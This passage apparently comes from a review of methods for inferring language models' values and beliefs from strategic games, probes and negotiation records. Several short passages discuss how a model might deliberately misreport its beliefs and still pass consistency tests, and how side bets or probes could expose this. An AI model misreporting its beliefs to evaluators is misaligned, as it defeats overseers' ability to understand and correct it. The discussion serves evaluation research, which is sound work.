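Each game had 500 scenarios, which varied the payoffs, the number of rounds, the initial gap in earnings, the environmental stakes and the partner's rule, so that different motives would lead to different choices. In some scenarios, for example, contributing to the public good harmed the environment, so a player who cared about the partner would contribute while one who cared about the environment would not.

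Varying the risk of loss serves a similar purpose. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the partner always contributes 6. If falling short means a 90% chance of losing everything, a selfish player should contribute the missing 4 and keep 6, because contributing nothing leaves 1 on average. If falling short means only a 10% chance of losing half, contributing nothing leaves 9.5 on average. A player who still contributes 4 must have another motive or be making a mistake.

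The partner was a script that might contribute a fixed amount, copy the player's last choice, punish a low contribution for one round, make up a shortfall left in the previous round, or harvest less as the stock ran down. The researchers stated the script's rule in the prompt and used it to calculate the expected utility of each action. If the language model understands and believes the rule, a low contribution cannot come from a mistaken prediction about the partner.

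Models may not understand what they are told about an opponent. Zhang and Sarkar's models often missed the best response even when the prompt described how deeply their opponent reasoned. A partner who always contributes 6 is easier to respond to, but responding to one whose rule depends on earlier rounds still requires some calculation.

The players were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played with 24 persona prompts, which told it what to care about, and in a control condition without a persona prompt. In every condition, each model played 100 of the scenarios ten times and the other 400 once. The repetitions help show how consistent each model's choices are.

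### Generous in tests, selfish in games

The same models also chose from 220 menus of options in the fifteen tests that had no responding partner. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to these choices, allowing for only two kinds of error, imprecision and lapses.

In the control condition, the estimates from the tests and the games were very different. In the tests, all three models weighted their own earnings and the recipient's about equally, but in every game they put almost none of that weight on the partner's earnings. They also put much less weight on the environment in the games. Concern about the gap in earnings was close to zero in both settings.

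In the last round of the public-goods game described above, a player that cares only about earnings contributes if its *s* is above one third. An evaluator who relied on the tests would expect these models to contribute all 10 tokens in that round, while one who relied on the games would expect them to contribute none.

Difficulty with planning can't fully explain why the models weren't more generous in the games. Abels and colleagues looked only at the final round, where neither discounting nor short planning can affect the choice because no rounds follow. They used the parameters fitted to the tests to predict what the models would do. In all three games, every model earned more for itself than predicted. The difference was especially clear for Muse and Qwen in the public-goods game, where they earned a lot and left their partners with little.

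A tendency to repeat moves could still affect the choice in the last round, except in scenarios with only one round. The models may also have treated a partner that follows a rule printed in the prompt as a computer program with no use for money, and a passive recipient as more like a person. In that case, disclosing the rule would remove uncertainty about the partner's behaviour but also weaken the reason to be generous.

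A partner's high earnings would not have proved generosity either. In the collective-risk dilemma, a selfish player who prevents a loss protects both players. In the common-pool game, harvesting less can raise a player's own earnings by reducing crowding. Partners did better in these two games than in the public-goods game, even though the estimates of *s* were close to zero in all three.

### Recovering assigned preferences

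Abels and colleagues could check their method using the persona prompts. Each prompt described a set of priorities in ordinary language, such as caring equally about one's own and other people's material well-being. They could compare the estimated weights with the intended ones for 23 of the 24 personas; the other persona cared about nothing, so it had no weights to recover.

The estimates broadly matched the instructions. The correlation between intended and estimated weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public-goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the tests. Across the games, the average estimate of *s* was 0.05 for personas told to care only about their own earnings and 0.93 for those told to care only about other people's.

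The method was less reliable for finer distinctions. It barely distinguished personas with intended weights on earnings of 1/3 and 1/2, whose estimates in the games averaged 0.47 and 0.48. Some estimates also depended heavily on the setting. The table shows the average environmental weight for a persona told to care only about the environment.

| Setting | Intended weight | Estimated weight |
|---|---|---|
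| Collective-risk dilemma | 1 | 0.99 |
| Tests without a responding partner | 1 | 0.95 |
| Public-goods game | 1 | 0.88 |
| Common-pool resource dilemma | 1 | 0.42 |

The low figure for the common-pool game could have several causes. The language models may have failed to follow the instruction in that game, or the utility function and error terms may have described their choices badly. The game may also make environmental concern hard to detect, because restraint can serve a player's own interests too. Unless researchers know independently what a language model values, they cannot tell from an estimate that misses its target whether the language model or the estimation method is at fault.

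Abels and colleagues therefore tested whether the estimates could predict choices in scenarios not used for fitting. The full model predicted better than one that fitted preferences but assumed near-perfect planning and choice. It also predicted better than one that kept the intended preferences and fitted only the errors, which suggests that the language models' departures from their instructions were partly systematic.

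The second comparison does not show that all five kinds of error are needed, because a model that assumes near-perfect choices will do badly whenever the data contain mistakes. None of the four rival models fitted preferences with precision as the only error term, which would have shown how much the other error terms add.

### From one game to another

A good measure of values should help predict behaviour in a new game. Abels and colleagues used the parameters fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without adjusting them. They compared these predictions to those for a perfect planner with the preferences stated in the persona prompt.

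The transferred parameters usually predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as the perfect planner did. The exceptions were predictions of Qwen's choices in the common-pool game and of Muse's public-goods choices from its common-pool play. Parameters from the collective-risk dilemma transferred best, possibly because that game combines a personal cost of contributing with a shared loss to avoid.

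Preferences estimated in one game also correlated with those estimated in another about as strongly as the intended preferences did, and sometimes more strongly. For earnings and the environment, they predicted preferences in the other game better than preferences estimated from the tests did. To predict how a model will behave in one strategic setting, an evaluator may therefore learn more from another strategic setting than from dictator-style choices.

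This evidence mostly concerns preferences that the researchers assigned. The prediction results average over the 23 personas, whose instructions differ widely, and this makes behaviour easier to predict. In the control condition, which is closer to a test of a model's own values, the low weight on the partner's earnings was consistent across games but the environmental weight was not. The researchers also transferred preferences and errors together, so some of the predictive success may come from errors that stayed the same.

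Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. They used only one wording for each game and persona, and they did not test partners that adapt or whose rules are unknown. They warn that with such partners, a model's inaccurate expectations could distort the estimates of its preferences.

This could happen in the collective-risk dilemma. Suppose the threshold is again 10, the partner contributes 6, and falling short means a 90% chance of losing everything. If the prompt does not state the partner's rule, a selfish player may wrongly expect a contribution of 2. It will then contribute 8, because keeping 2 tokens is better than the expected 1 token from contributing nothing. An analyst who assumes the player knew the rule will see no financial reason for four of the tokens it contributed. Contributions also benefit the environment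 in this game, so the analyst may mistake the player's pessimism for environmental concern.

### Taking payoffs as given instead

Other researchers have done the reverse, estimating how a model reasons about its opponents while taking its preferences as known. For example, *Escaping the Nash Trap* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, presented at the 2026 Conference on Language Modeling) uses choices in one-shot games to infer what language models assume about their opponents' reasoning. To infer such assumptions from choices alone, the analyst generally has to know the payoffs that matter to the player.

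Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, estimated the depth of reasoning of 22 language models from their play in 13 games. They assumed that each player's utility was the number in the payoff table, and they used a cognitive hierarchy model in which level-0 players choose at random. For each game, they fitted two parameters, the average depth of reasoning and a scaling factor for the game's context. A player's choice precision is its depth multiplied by this factor, so deeper reasoners also make fewer mistakes.

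This approach can misclassify kindness as poor reasoning. If utility is the player's own payoff, then in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma a level-0 player should cooperate exactly half the time, and every player above level 0 should cooperate less than that. A language model that cooperates 90% of the time out of concern for the other player does not match any reasoning depth. The closest fit is level 0, which involves no strategic reasoning.

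The two groups also interpret persona prompts differently. Abels and colleagues used them to change a model's preferences. Jia and colleagues added demographic descriptions to prompts and reported that GPT-4o reasoned more strategically when given female traits than when given male ones. But these descriptions may also change how much weight the model gives to the other player's payoff. With utility fixed at the player's own payoff, any such change would appear as a difference in reasoning.

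In the joint project, both agents looked altruistic to an analyst who assumed their beliefs were correct, and optimistic to one who assumed they were selfish. The first analyst attributes to altruism what the second attributes to optimistic beliefs, and both can fit the choices perfectly.

Comparisons between language models have the same weakness. Kader and Lee (2024) used level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to analyse how language models play three classic games in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They found that language models trained to reason before answering showed better strategic reasoning than standard ones and often matched or exceeded people. But when such a model plays differently from a standard one in a game where generosity matters, the difference could come from its reasoning or its preferences.

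### What a fitted precision measures

In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined their earlier study of 1,855 games among seven models and found several problems with treating fitted choice precision as a measure of rationality, as researchers sometimes do.

Precision depends on the units of the payoffs. If every payoff is ten times as large and the choices stay the same, the fitted precision will be a tenth as large. Fitted precision may also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. Raising the temperature may make a model look less rational without changing anything it has learned.

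Estimated precision also depends on the utilities the researcher assumes. Pechon-Elkins and Chun estimated precision in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using a utility formula that combined immediate payoffs with an allowance for future rounds. For all six models with usable data, the estimate was zero, the value for random choice. Yet these models cooperated in about 85% to 99.5% of rounds, so their choices were far from random, and the zero means only that the assumed utilities did not explain them.

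The first version of the study also recorded some of the models' answers incorrectly. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, and some models used all of them on hidden reasoning before giving a visible answer. When this happened, the software filled in a default move without warning. In the prisoner's dilemma, the default was to defect, and it replaced 78% of the moves by Kimi K2, a reasoning model. The researchers had credited this model with "strategic defection timing" and given it a precision of 1.10, but have since withdrawn both findings.

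Another of their games involved bluffing. Each player drew a secret number from 1 to 6, claimed to have that number or a higher one, and decided which of the opponent's claims to challenge. Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared several explanations of when models bluffed on low numbers. The simplest, which gave each model a fixed rate of bluffing and ignored strategy, predicted new games at least as well as every equilibrium or quantal response model they tried. GPT-4o-mini bluffed least of the models with reliable data, 11% of the time, but had the highest fitted precision. High fitted precision can come from a steady habit that happens to agree with the researcher's formula.

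The bluffing habit may depend on how the game is described. When a more formal description replaced the original, GPT-4o-mini's bluffing on low numbers against a copy of itself rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's stayed at 59%. The cause is unclear, because the new description dropped the word "bluff" and also made the range of permitted claims more obvious. An evaluator's conclusion about which model was more deceptive could therefore have depended on which description they used.

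These problems affect the Preference-Behavior Model to different degrees. Changing the payoff units alters its precision but not the ratios between its preference weights. Abels and colleagues retried invalid answers up to three times and excluded any that were still invalid, so no default moves entered their data. Excluding answers can still bias the results if a language model fails more often in complicated scenarios. Their estimates also come from one sampling temperature, 0.6, and one wording of each game.

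### Recalling a familiar game

A language model may also choose an action because it recognises the game. The prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors appear in many textbooks, so a model can recall the standard answer instead of calculating it. None of the five error terms in the Preference-Behavior Model describes this directly. If the remembered answer is selfish, the fitted preferences may be selfish too.

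In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) separated recall from calculation by giving Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, unnamed zero-sum payoff tables filled with random numbers. The model had to state how often each player should choose each action. An answer counted as successful if the two players' possible gains from switching to their best responses added up to less than a fifth of the payoff range.

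The model solved familiar named games perfectly but succeeded on only 34% of two-by-two tables, 18% of three-by-three tables and 2% of five-by-five tables. These figures overstate its ability, because they count the best of four attempts at each game. Choosing the action with the best worst-case payoff succeeded on 72%, 74% and 28% of the same tables. Adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced the model's success on two-by-two tables to 10%.

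| Size of table | Original model | Best worst-case action | After training on solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 34% | 72% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 18% | 74% | 97% |
| 5 × 5 | 2% | 28% | 61% |

The last column shows the model after further training on only the two smaller sizes. Its improvement on five-by-five tables suggests that it had learned something about solving games, not just memorised more answers. The trained model also succeeded on about 95% of three-by-three games that the researchers had hidden inside twelve-by-twelve tables by adding actions no sensible player would choose. It almost always failed on ordinary twelve-by-twelve tables, so prompt length alone does not explain those failures.

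These results are for one small model and should not be applied to the much more capable systems of late 2026. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave answers in a valid format only 8% of the time, so Nie and colleagues did not treat its low score as a test of its reasoning.

In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) changed either the action names or the payoffs in familiar games. A model that relies on names should struggle with the first change, and one that relies on a remembered strategy should struggle with the second. They tested models released in 2024 and 2025, including several versions of Claude Sonnet. New names had little effect on the stronger models but made weaker ones, especially Mistral Large, less consistent. Changing the payoffs exposed more failures.

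In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a round of rock against paper counted three times as much as any other. In equilibrium, players choose scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. Many models still played all three about equally often, as in the ordinary game. Concern for the opponent is an unlikely reason because the game is zero-sum. It is more plausible that the models recalled the ordinary strategy or failed to calculate the new one.

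The result is harder to interpret when both players can gain. Georgousis and colleagues also gave the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs of a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too. Many models began to cooperate more, but Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 often remained cautious. They may have been following a remembered rule to defect, or they may have understood the new payoffs but expected their partner to play safe. Telling the models that their partner always cooperates would help separate these explanations.

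Procedurally generated games make recall less likely. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and Kotawala, 2026) generates new strategic environments because results from a few fixed games may not generalise to the varied settings in which companies deploy models. But new games do not remove the problem of failed calculation, and may make it worse.

A tester can check for failed calculation by doing the arithmetic for the model. Suppose the model plays a single round of the public-goods game above, with a partner who always contributes 5 and no environmental stakes. Contributing nothing leaves the model with 14 and the partner with 8, while contributing everything leaves them with 10 and 16. Including the nine contributions in between, the game is equivalent to a menu of eleven ways to divide money. If the model keeps its tokens in the game but picks a generous division from the menu, its selfish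 play cannot come from a stable preference over the payoffs alone. The tester could then state the eleven outcomes within the game itself. If the model becomes generous, failed calculation is a likely explanation. If it stays selfish, that would suggest the cause is its view of the partner or of the game.

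## Stated beliefs and internal representations of the opponent

Outside specially designed games, a language model usually has to form its own expectations of the other party. An evaluator could ask the model what it expects, as experimenters do with people, and then subtract the effect of that belief from its choices. In the joint project, knowing the belief would be enough to tell the selfish optimist (0.9) from the altruistic pessimist (0.6), but the evaluator has only the model's report of it. If the selfish optimist reports 0.6, the evaluator will conclude that it is altruistic.

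### Checking a stated belief against choices

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues test whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its decisions. They ask for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, so neither answer can influence the other. Their only assumption about the model's utility is that it depends solely on the model's action and the true state of the world. They derive two conditions that the answers should meet.

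The first condition is that once the tester knows the stated belief, the model's action should give no further information about the truth. Suppose a model states a 60% probability of heart disease for each of 100 patients and diagnoses it in 70 of the 100. In fact, 60 of the patients have the disease. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information, about 42 of the 70 diagnosed patients should have the disease, and about 18 of the other 30. If the true figures are 54 and 6, the diagnoses carry information missing from the stated probability. A model can meet this condition and still be wrong about the risk. If only 40 patients were ill, 28 among the 70 and 12 among the 30, the stated probability would be too high, but the diagnoses would add no information to it.

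The other condition, cyclic monotonicity, is that choices should shift in a consistent direction as the stated belief changes. The table shows how another model might act.

| Stated probability of disease | Diagnoses disease | Declines to diagnose | Rules disease out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 70% | 20% | 10% |

The tester tries to find a score for each action that reflects how much more worthwhile it is when the patient is ill than when healthy. With scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the averages in the three rows are 0.25, 0.45 and 0.80. These averages rise with the stated probability, so the choices pass. If the model chose the same way at 20% and 80% but differently at 50%, no set of scores would make the average rise at each step.

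A model that diagnosed disease less often as its stated probability of disease rose would also pass, because its choices would be consistent with a preference for wrong diagnoses. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of reversed preferences therefore remains, and ruling it out requires an assumption about the model's preferences.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that fails either condition cannot be an agent that holds the stated beliefs and belongs to a broad class of nearly rational decision makers. The class includes agents that follow the logit rule and agents that weigh expected utility against staying close to a default policy. A model that passes both conditions is observationally equivalent to some agent of roughly this kind, but this does not prove that it holds the stated beliefs. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately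 misreporting its beliefs.

### Results from medical decisions

They applied the tests to four models from 2025 on four diagnostic tasks: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. Each task had 200 cases with five repetitions. To measure how much information the stated probabilities left out, they predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability alone, then from both the probability and the model's action.

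| Model | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the action | Tasks in which choices clearly shifted consistently with stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

A formal test rejected the first condition for all 16 combinations of model and task, but adding the action reliably improved prediction in only eight. On the second condition, nine combinations clearly passed and one, Llama-4 Scout on fever, clearly failed. The other six were compatible with choices that sometimes did not change when beliefs did.

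A model can fail the first condition slightly without hiding anything. For example, a model that rounds its answers may report 60% for every patient whose risk it puts between 55% and 65%, yet diagnose disease more often in the riskier ones. A model also doesn't have to be good at probability to pass. Every model's stated probabilities broke a basic rule for combining probabilities more than a statistical benchmark did, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily follow this rule well.

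### Applying the tests to opponents

In a one-shot game with simultaneous moves, the opponent's action takes the place of the patient's condition. The tester gives the model evidence about many opponents, such as records of their past play. For each opponent, the tester asks for a probability in one conversation and an action in another, then compares both with what the opponent did. The payoffs must stay the same throughout.

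The requirement that utility depend only on the action and the true state becomes an exclusion restriction on the evidence about the opponent, and reciprocity violates it. Suppose a model gives every opponent a 0.6 probability of joining but joins more often with those who have a friendly record, and those opponents do join more often. The first condition fails, either because the model expected more from the friendly opponents than it said, or because it expected the same from everyone and preferred to help the friendly ones. Yamin and colleagues' method would attribute the whole difference in the model's choices to belief. That makes sense for a diagnosis, but in a game it could hide the value the evaluator is trying to measure.

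The tests also need to change when the opponent can react. In the ultimatum game, generous offers are accepted more often, so the model's action will predict the outcome even if its stated beliefs are complete. The tester can avoid this by having each responder set a minimum acceptable offer in advance and treating that minimum as the unknown state. The model then has to state a probability for each possible minimum. In a repeated game, the unknown state is the opponent's whole rule for responding to earlier moves.

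Playing against a copy causes a different problem, because some feature of the prompt may push both players towards the same action. The model's choice will then predict its partner's, even after the tester accounts for the model's stated belief about what the partner will do.

An evaluator can mismeasure an agent's altruism even when the agent passes both tests. Suppose the selfish agent's beliefs about three groups of opponents are 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6, but it always reports two thirds of its belief, so it says 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. It joins 90%, 73% and 45% of the time. Its reports leave nothing out, because each one corresponds to exactly one belief, and its choices shift consistently with them. An evaluator who treats the reports as the agent's true beliefs will calculate that the agent puts a weight of 0.5 on the other party's payoff in all three cases.

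### How well stated beliefs match play in games

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) compared a model's stated beliefs with its actions in five small games of hidden information, including simplified poker and Liar's Dice. At every decision, they asked the model for an action and then, in a separate call, for its beliefs about what the opponent was hiding. They calculated which actions were best responses to those beliefs, assuming that later play would be close to equilibrium. The games were zero-sum, so simple altruism cannot explain a mismatch between beliefs and actions.

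The three models were open-weight, with 12 to 14 billion parameters. Kingston and colleagues looked separately at the games and opponents for which a model's action usually changed with the situation. There, Qwen's actions matched its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than random choice would, Mistral's matched 17 points more often, and OLMo's matched 4 points less often. Equilibrium play varies with the situation in 38 combinations of model, game and opponent. In 10 of these, the model's action never varied, so it could match a stated belief only by coincidence.

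The prompts may have caused some of the mismatch. The prompt asking for beliefs told the model to assume that it could not exploit its opponent, while the prompt asking for an action did not mention the opponent's skill. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether a model ignores its stated belief or acts on a different, unstated one.

Stated beliefs can also be badly wrong. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama-3.1-70B in two-player poker. They compared these with two Bayesian calculations, one using only the cards and the other also using the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the calculation that used only the cards. It gave "trash" hands a probability of 17%, compared with 66% in the Bayesian benchmark. Its beliefs changed three to six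 times too much during play, and the changes were almost unrelated to the strength of the evidence (a correlation of about 0.06).

If the model acted on its stated 17% estimate, an evaluator could use that figure to infer the model's values, even if the estimate were inaccurate. But if the model bets as though weak hands were common, an evaluator who relies on the 17% may mistake sensible calls for recklessness or a preference for letting the opponent win.

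More recent models can act much more consistently with their stated beliefs. Zhang and Sarkar used another language model to extract the opponent's expected action from each player's written reasoning. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, the players' actions closely followed the beliefs they had written down, even when those beliefs were wrong. Consistency broke down when the players had to infer the opponent's depth of reasoning from noisy records. It also broke down in one extreme case with precise records, where the players identified the most sophisticated opponents almost exactly but in 64 of 80 trials chose the action of a player who does not reason about others at all.

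Stated beliefs and actions are more likely to agree under this method than under Yamin and colleagues', because both come from the same chain of reasoning. A model that writes down an expectation and then calculates a response to it will usually look consistent, but it may act on a different expectation when not asked to reason aloud.

### Reading beliefs from internal activity

A researcher with access to a model's internal activity does not have to rely on the model's statements. They can instead train a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts a known fact from the numbers inside a network. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) gives a reason to expect that such probes could find beliefs about opponents. A network trained to predict poker game records can do so best by tracking which hands each player might hold.

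In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated games with two actions, a three-player version of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one who does not know a secret word. They trained probes to predict hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy or card, from each model's internal activity just before it chose an action. They also asked the models for the same facts directly.

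The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for four of the five kinds of fact. The exception was the secret word, for which Sobotka and colleagues had to use a cruder method than a trained probe. They call the models' failure to form or report accurate beliefs the observation-belief gap. As a game went on, the internal estimates that the probes found responded less appropriately to new evidence, and by round 10 of the two-action games, the correlation between actual and ideal updates had fallen below half its initial value.

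The belief-action gap is the models' failure to use the information they have. In about 95% of the two-action games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Llama closed only 34.4% of the distance between random and ideal payoffs, and the best response to the probe's estimate would have closed 96.2% of the remaining distance. Best responses to the models' stated beliefs would also have earned more than their actual play.

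A model that cares about its opponent might also give up points in this way. In one prompt that Sobotka and colleagues published, if the opponent plays B, action A gives the model 4.4 points and the opponent 8.9, while action B gives the model 7.9 and the opponent 5.3. A player who cared equally about both would choose A, because its combined total is 13.3 points and B's is 13.2. But the researchers told the model that all players wanted to maximise their own points, and another result suggests a simpler cause, a preference for the label "A". The models often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled "A", but much less when it was labelled "B". When the researchers swapped the labels, the extra probability moved to the action now labelled "A".

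The gap between stated beliefs and actions may be smaller in newer systems. For GPT-5.4 mini, whose internal activity is not public, it largely disappeared in the two-action games but returned in the three-action games.

These probes can also mislead value inference because researchers train them to predict the truth. Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can extract, whether or not the model uses it. If opponents join 60% of the time, a probe trained on their behaviour will learn to output 0.6 even when the selfish optimist believes the probability is 0.9. The evaluator will then mistake optimism for altruism, just as an economist who assumes equilibrium beliefs would.

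A model may also choose well without using the variable that a probe is meant to detect. In one version of the games, the opponent was one of two types with different payoffs. The type was very hard to identify with probes, yet Llama chose the best response to it 94% of the time. Llama may have based its choices directly on the opponent's past moves.

### Changing the belief

An intervention can show whether a model uses a belief. Sobotka and colleagues steered each model with a control vector taken from the probe, to make it represent a different opponent. They then compared its play with how it played when it actually faced that opponent. In the two-action games, steering brought the two closer together in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, steering did no better than chance. When the researchers instead wrote the probe's estimate into the prompt,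 the models' play changed considerably, but their payoffs did not consistently improve.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, changed the beliefs that poker-playing models had written down about their opponents, without intervening on the models' internal activity. Each model kept a numerical profile of each opponent and consulted it before acting. When the researchers changed one trait in a profile, such as aggressiveness, and kept the rest of the situation the same, the model's action changed in 26–27% of cases, and 88–89% of those changes were in the expected direction. This is evidence that the choice was partly a best response, because the model acted differently when it had reason to expect the opponent to behave differently. It does not show how the model uses expectations that it forms itself and never writes down.

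An intervention can also change a choice without changing any belief about the opponent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, studied a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. When asked just to name an action, three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected. They then examined which action each layer favoured. In Llama-3-8B, the first three quarters of the layers favoured defection. The probability of cooperation then rose to 0.95 near the end, before the last layer reduced it to 0.39. Llama-3-70B had a similar late rise, but its last layer reduced the probability only to 0.82.

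Holding a single internal direction at different values in one layer moved Llama-3-8B's probability of cooperating from zero to 0.925. Two results count against calling this direction generosity or trust in the partner. Pushing in the same direction during a stag hunt made the model more likely to hunt hare, the safe choice, although an agent that trusts its partner should be more willing to hunt stag. Replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", while keeping the payoffs the same, reduced the larger models' cooperation from 100% to between 36% and 52%.

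The labels therefore caused much of the cooperation. They might have done so by changing what the models expected from a partner who saw the same labels. A tester could check this by stating the partner's policy under both sets of labels. The larger models stopped cooperating when they played against Llama-3-8B, so they did respond to their partners. An evaluator who saw only the larger models' games with one another could have credited them with generosity or trust, even though different labels would have halved their cooperation.

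The internal evidence also has weaknesses. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos intervened only in Llama-3-8B, the one model that normally defected. When they used fresh prompts to repeat their procedure for finding the direction, they got an almost unrelated direction, and holding it at different values had little effect.

### Telling a changed belief from a changed preference

Steering can also target preferences. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) used probes and a related method to make Llama-3.3-70B more altruistic as a responder in the ultimatum game. A responder has nothing to predict, so steering can change a choice without changing a prediction about the opponent. A change in choice after steering therefore does not by itself show whether the intervention changed a belief or a preference.

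In the joint project, a tester could find out whether an intervention changed the system's belief or its altruism. The altruistic pessimist has a belief of 0.6 that the other party will join and puts a weight of 0.5 on that party's payoff. One intervention lowers its belief to 0.4 and another removes its altruism, and either one reduces its joining rate from 90% to 45%. The tester can then offer it two further choices. The first is between a sure 5 and a private bet that pays 10 if the other party joins. The second is whether to give up 1 so that a powerless recipient gets 3.

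| Choice | No intervention | Belief lowered to 0.4 | Altruism removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the project | 90% | 45% | 45% |
| Takes the bet | 73% | 27% | 73% |
| Makes the gift | 62% | 62% | 27% |

The bet depends on the agent's belief but not on its altruism, and the gift depends on its altruism but not on its belief. If the intervention merely made the agent more erratic, all three rates would move towards 50%. If it made the word "join" less attractive, the effect on the project should disappear when the tester renames the actions.

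### Choosing between outside and inside tests

Tests that use only a model's answers work on closed models, but they check a stated belief against the same choices that the evaluator wants to explain. They can show that a report is incomplete, but they cannot detect one that misstates every belief in the same way. The bet would help detect such a report, because the selfish agent that reports 0.6 while believing 0.9 would take it 98% of the time, whereas an agent that believed 0.6 would take it 73% of the time. A model that wanted to appear pessimistic could still bet as if it were, though this would lower its expected winnings.

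A model that controls only its answers has a harder time deceiving a probe, so internal tests are useful when an evaluator suspects misreporting. But a probe that finds more accurate information than the model stated does not prove that the model lied, because it may have failed to retrieve or use that information. Only an intervention shows that a representation affects the choice, and a weak effect is ambiguous. Sobotka and colleagues point out that the model may convert its beliefs into actions poorly, or that it may rely on a richer representation that the probe only partly captures.

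An evaluator without access to a model's internal activity can apply the same reasoning to a change in the prompt, such as a new sentence about the opponent's past behaviour. If the sentence changes how often the model joins and how often it takes the bet, but not how often it makes the gift, the sentence probably changed only the model's belief. If the frequency of the gift changes too, the sentence probably also changed how much the model cares about the people it deals with.

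## Evidence from negotiations and markets

An evaluator who studies a working agent usually has only a record of offers, prices and messages in which every party was adapting to the others. The evaluator usually cannot tell the agent how its opponents will behave or offer it side bets that reveal its beliefs.

### Negotiation on the GLEE platform

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, collected such a record on GLEE, a competition platform for language-based games. Agents on GLEE split a pot of money, negotiate the sale of a single item, or play a persuasion game in which a seller recommends products of uncertain quality to a buyer. Over 15 days in August 2026, the researchers' five agents played 298,357 games and made about 3.1 million decisions.

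Zhang and colleagues used fixed rules to label opponents by their behaviour. In the negotiation game, an opponent was labelled "competitive–hardline" if, for example, it stalled or made mostly unfavourable offers, and "manipulative" if it repeatedly reversed the direction of its offers. There were seven labels, and an opponent could have several or none. "Competitive–hardline" was the most common label in both the splitting game (11% of games) and the negotiation game (45%). In at least two thirds of the splitting games, the opponent fitted none of the labels.

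The researchers describe the labels as observable proxies and make no claim about intent. That caution is warranted because each side in the negotiation game has a private valuation of the item. The rules would label a seller hardline for repeatedly naming a high price, whether it wants a large share of the gains, expects the buyer to give in, or values the item at almost that price.

They also labelled their own agents' behaviour, and classed it as "assertive" in 82% of negotiation games. But "assertive" was the default label when no other rule applied, so some of those games may have received it only because the rules detected nothing.

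Zhang and colleagues ran further games to test whether more information about an opponent helps. They used two versions of each agent, one of which could use extra details of the game so far, such as how many offers the opponent had made and whether it had been rigid. The comparison covered only opponents that had already shown a particular profile, so it did not test the value of the profile itself. Each score is a percentile rank among other agents' results in the same role and settings.

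| Game | Games with extra information | Games without | Difference in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a pot | 17 | 21 | +2.5 | −13.1 to +18.6 |
| Negotiation | 50 | 50 | +1.9 | −8.4 to +12.2 |
| Persuasion | 46 | 34 | −1.5 | −13.0 to +10.2 |
| Persuasion, revised agent | 93 | 101 | +7.3 | −0.4 to +15.0 |

All four intervals include zero. The estimates are imprecise despite the huge dataset because only 412 games met the conditions for the comparison. The revised persuasion agent could use the information to change its message or purchase directly. The earlier one could use it only to choose a general strategy, and a different strategy sometimes led to the same message. In a separate simulation, the information changed the chosen strategy in 64% of persuasion cases but barely changed the average score.

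Even a clear improvement would have revealed little about a language model's values, because the agents follow hand-built decision steps. Software reads the state of the game, selects a strategy and checks that the proposed move is legal. Some moves come from fixed economic formulas and others from Claude Sonnet 5. A fixed rule supplies the move if Claude's answer is missing, invalid or over budget. In negotiation, the better-informed version could switch to a "hard anchor" strategy against a rigid opponent because the researchers had written a rule for it. An observer who saw only the offers might wrongly attribute the toughness to Claude. The evaluator would first have to separate Claude's moves from the software's, and could then try to fit preferences and beliefs to Claude's moves, as Ficici and Pfeffer did for players' moves in Colored Trails.

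### Telling collusion from independent best responses

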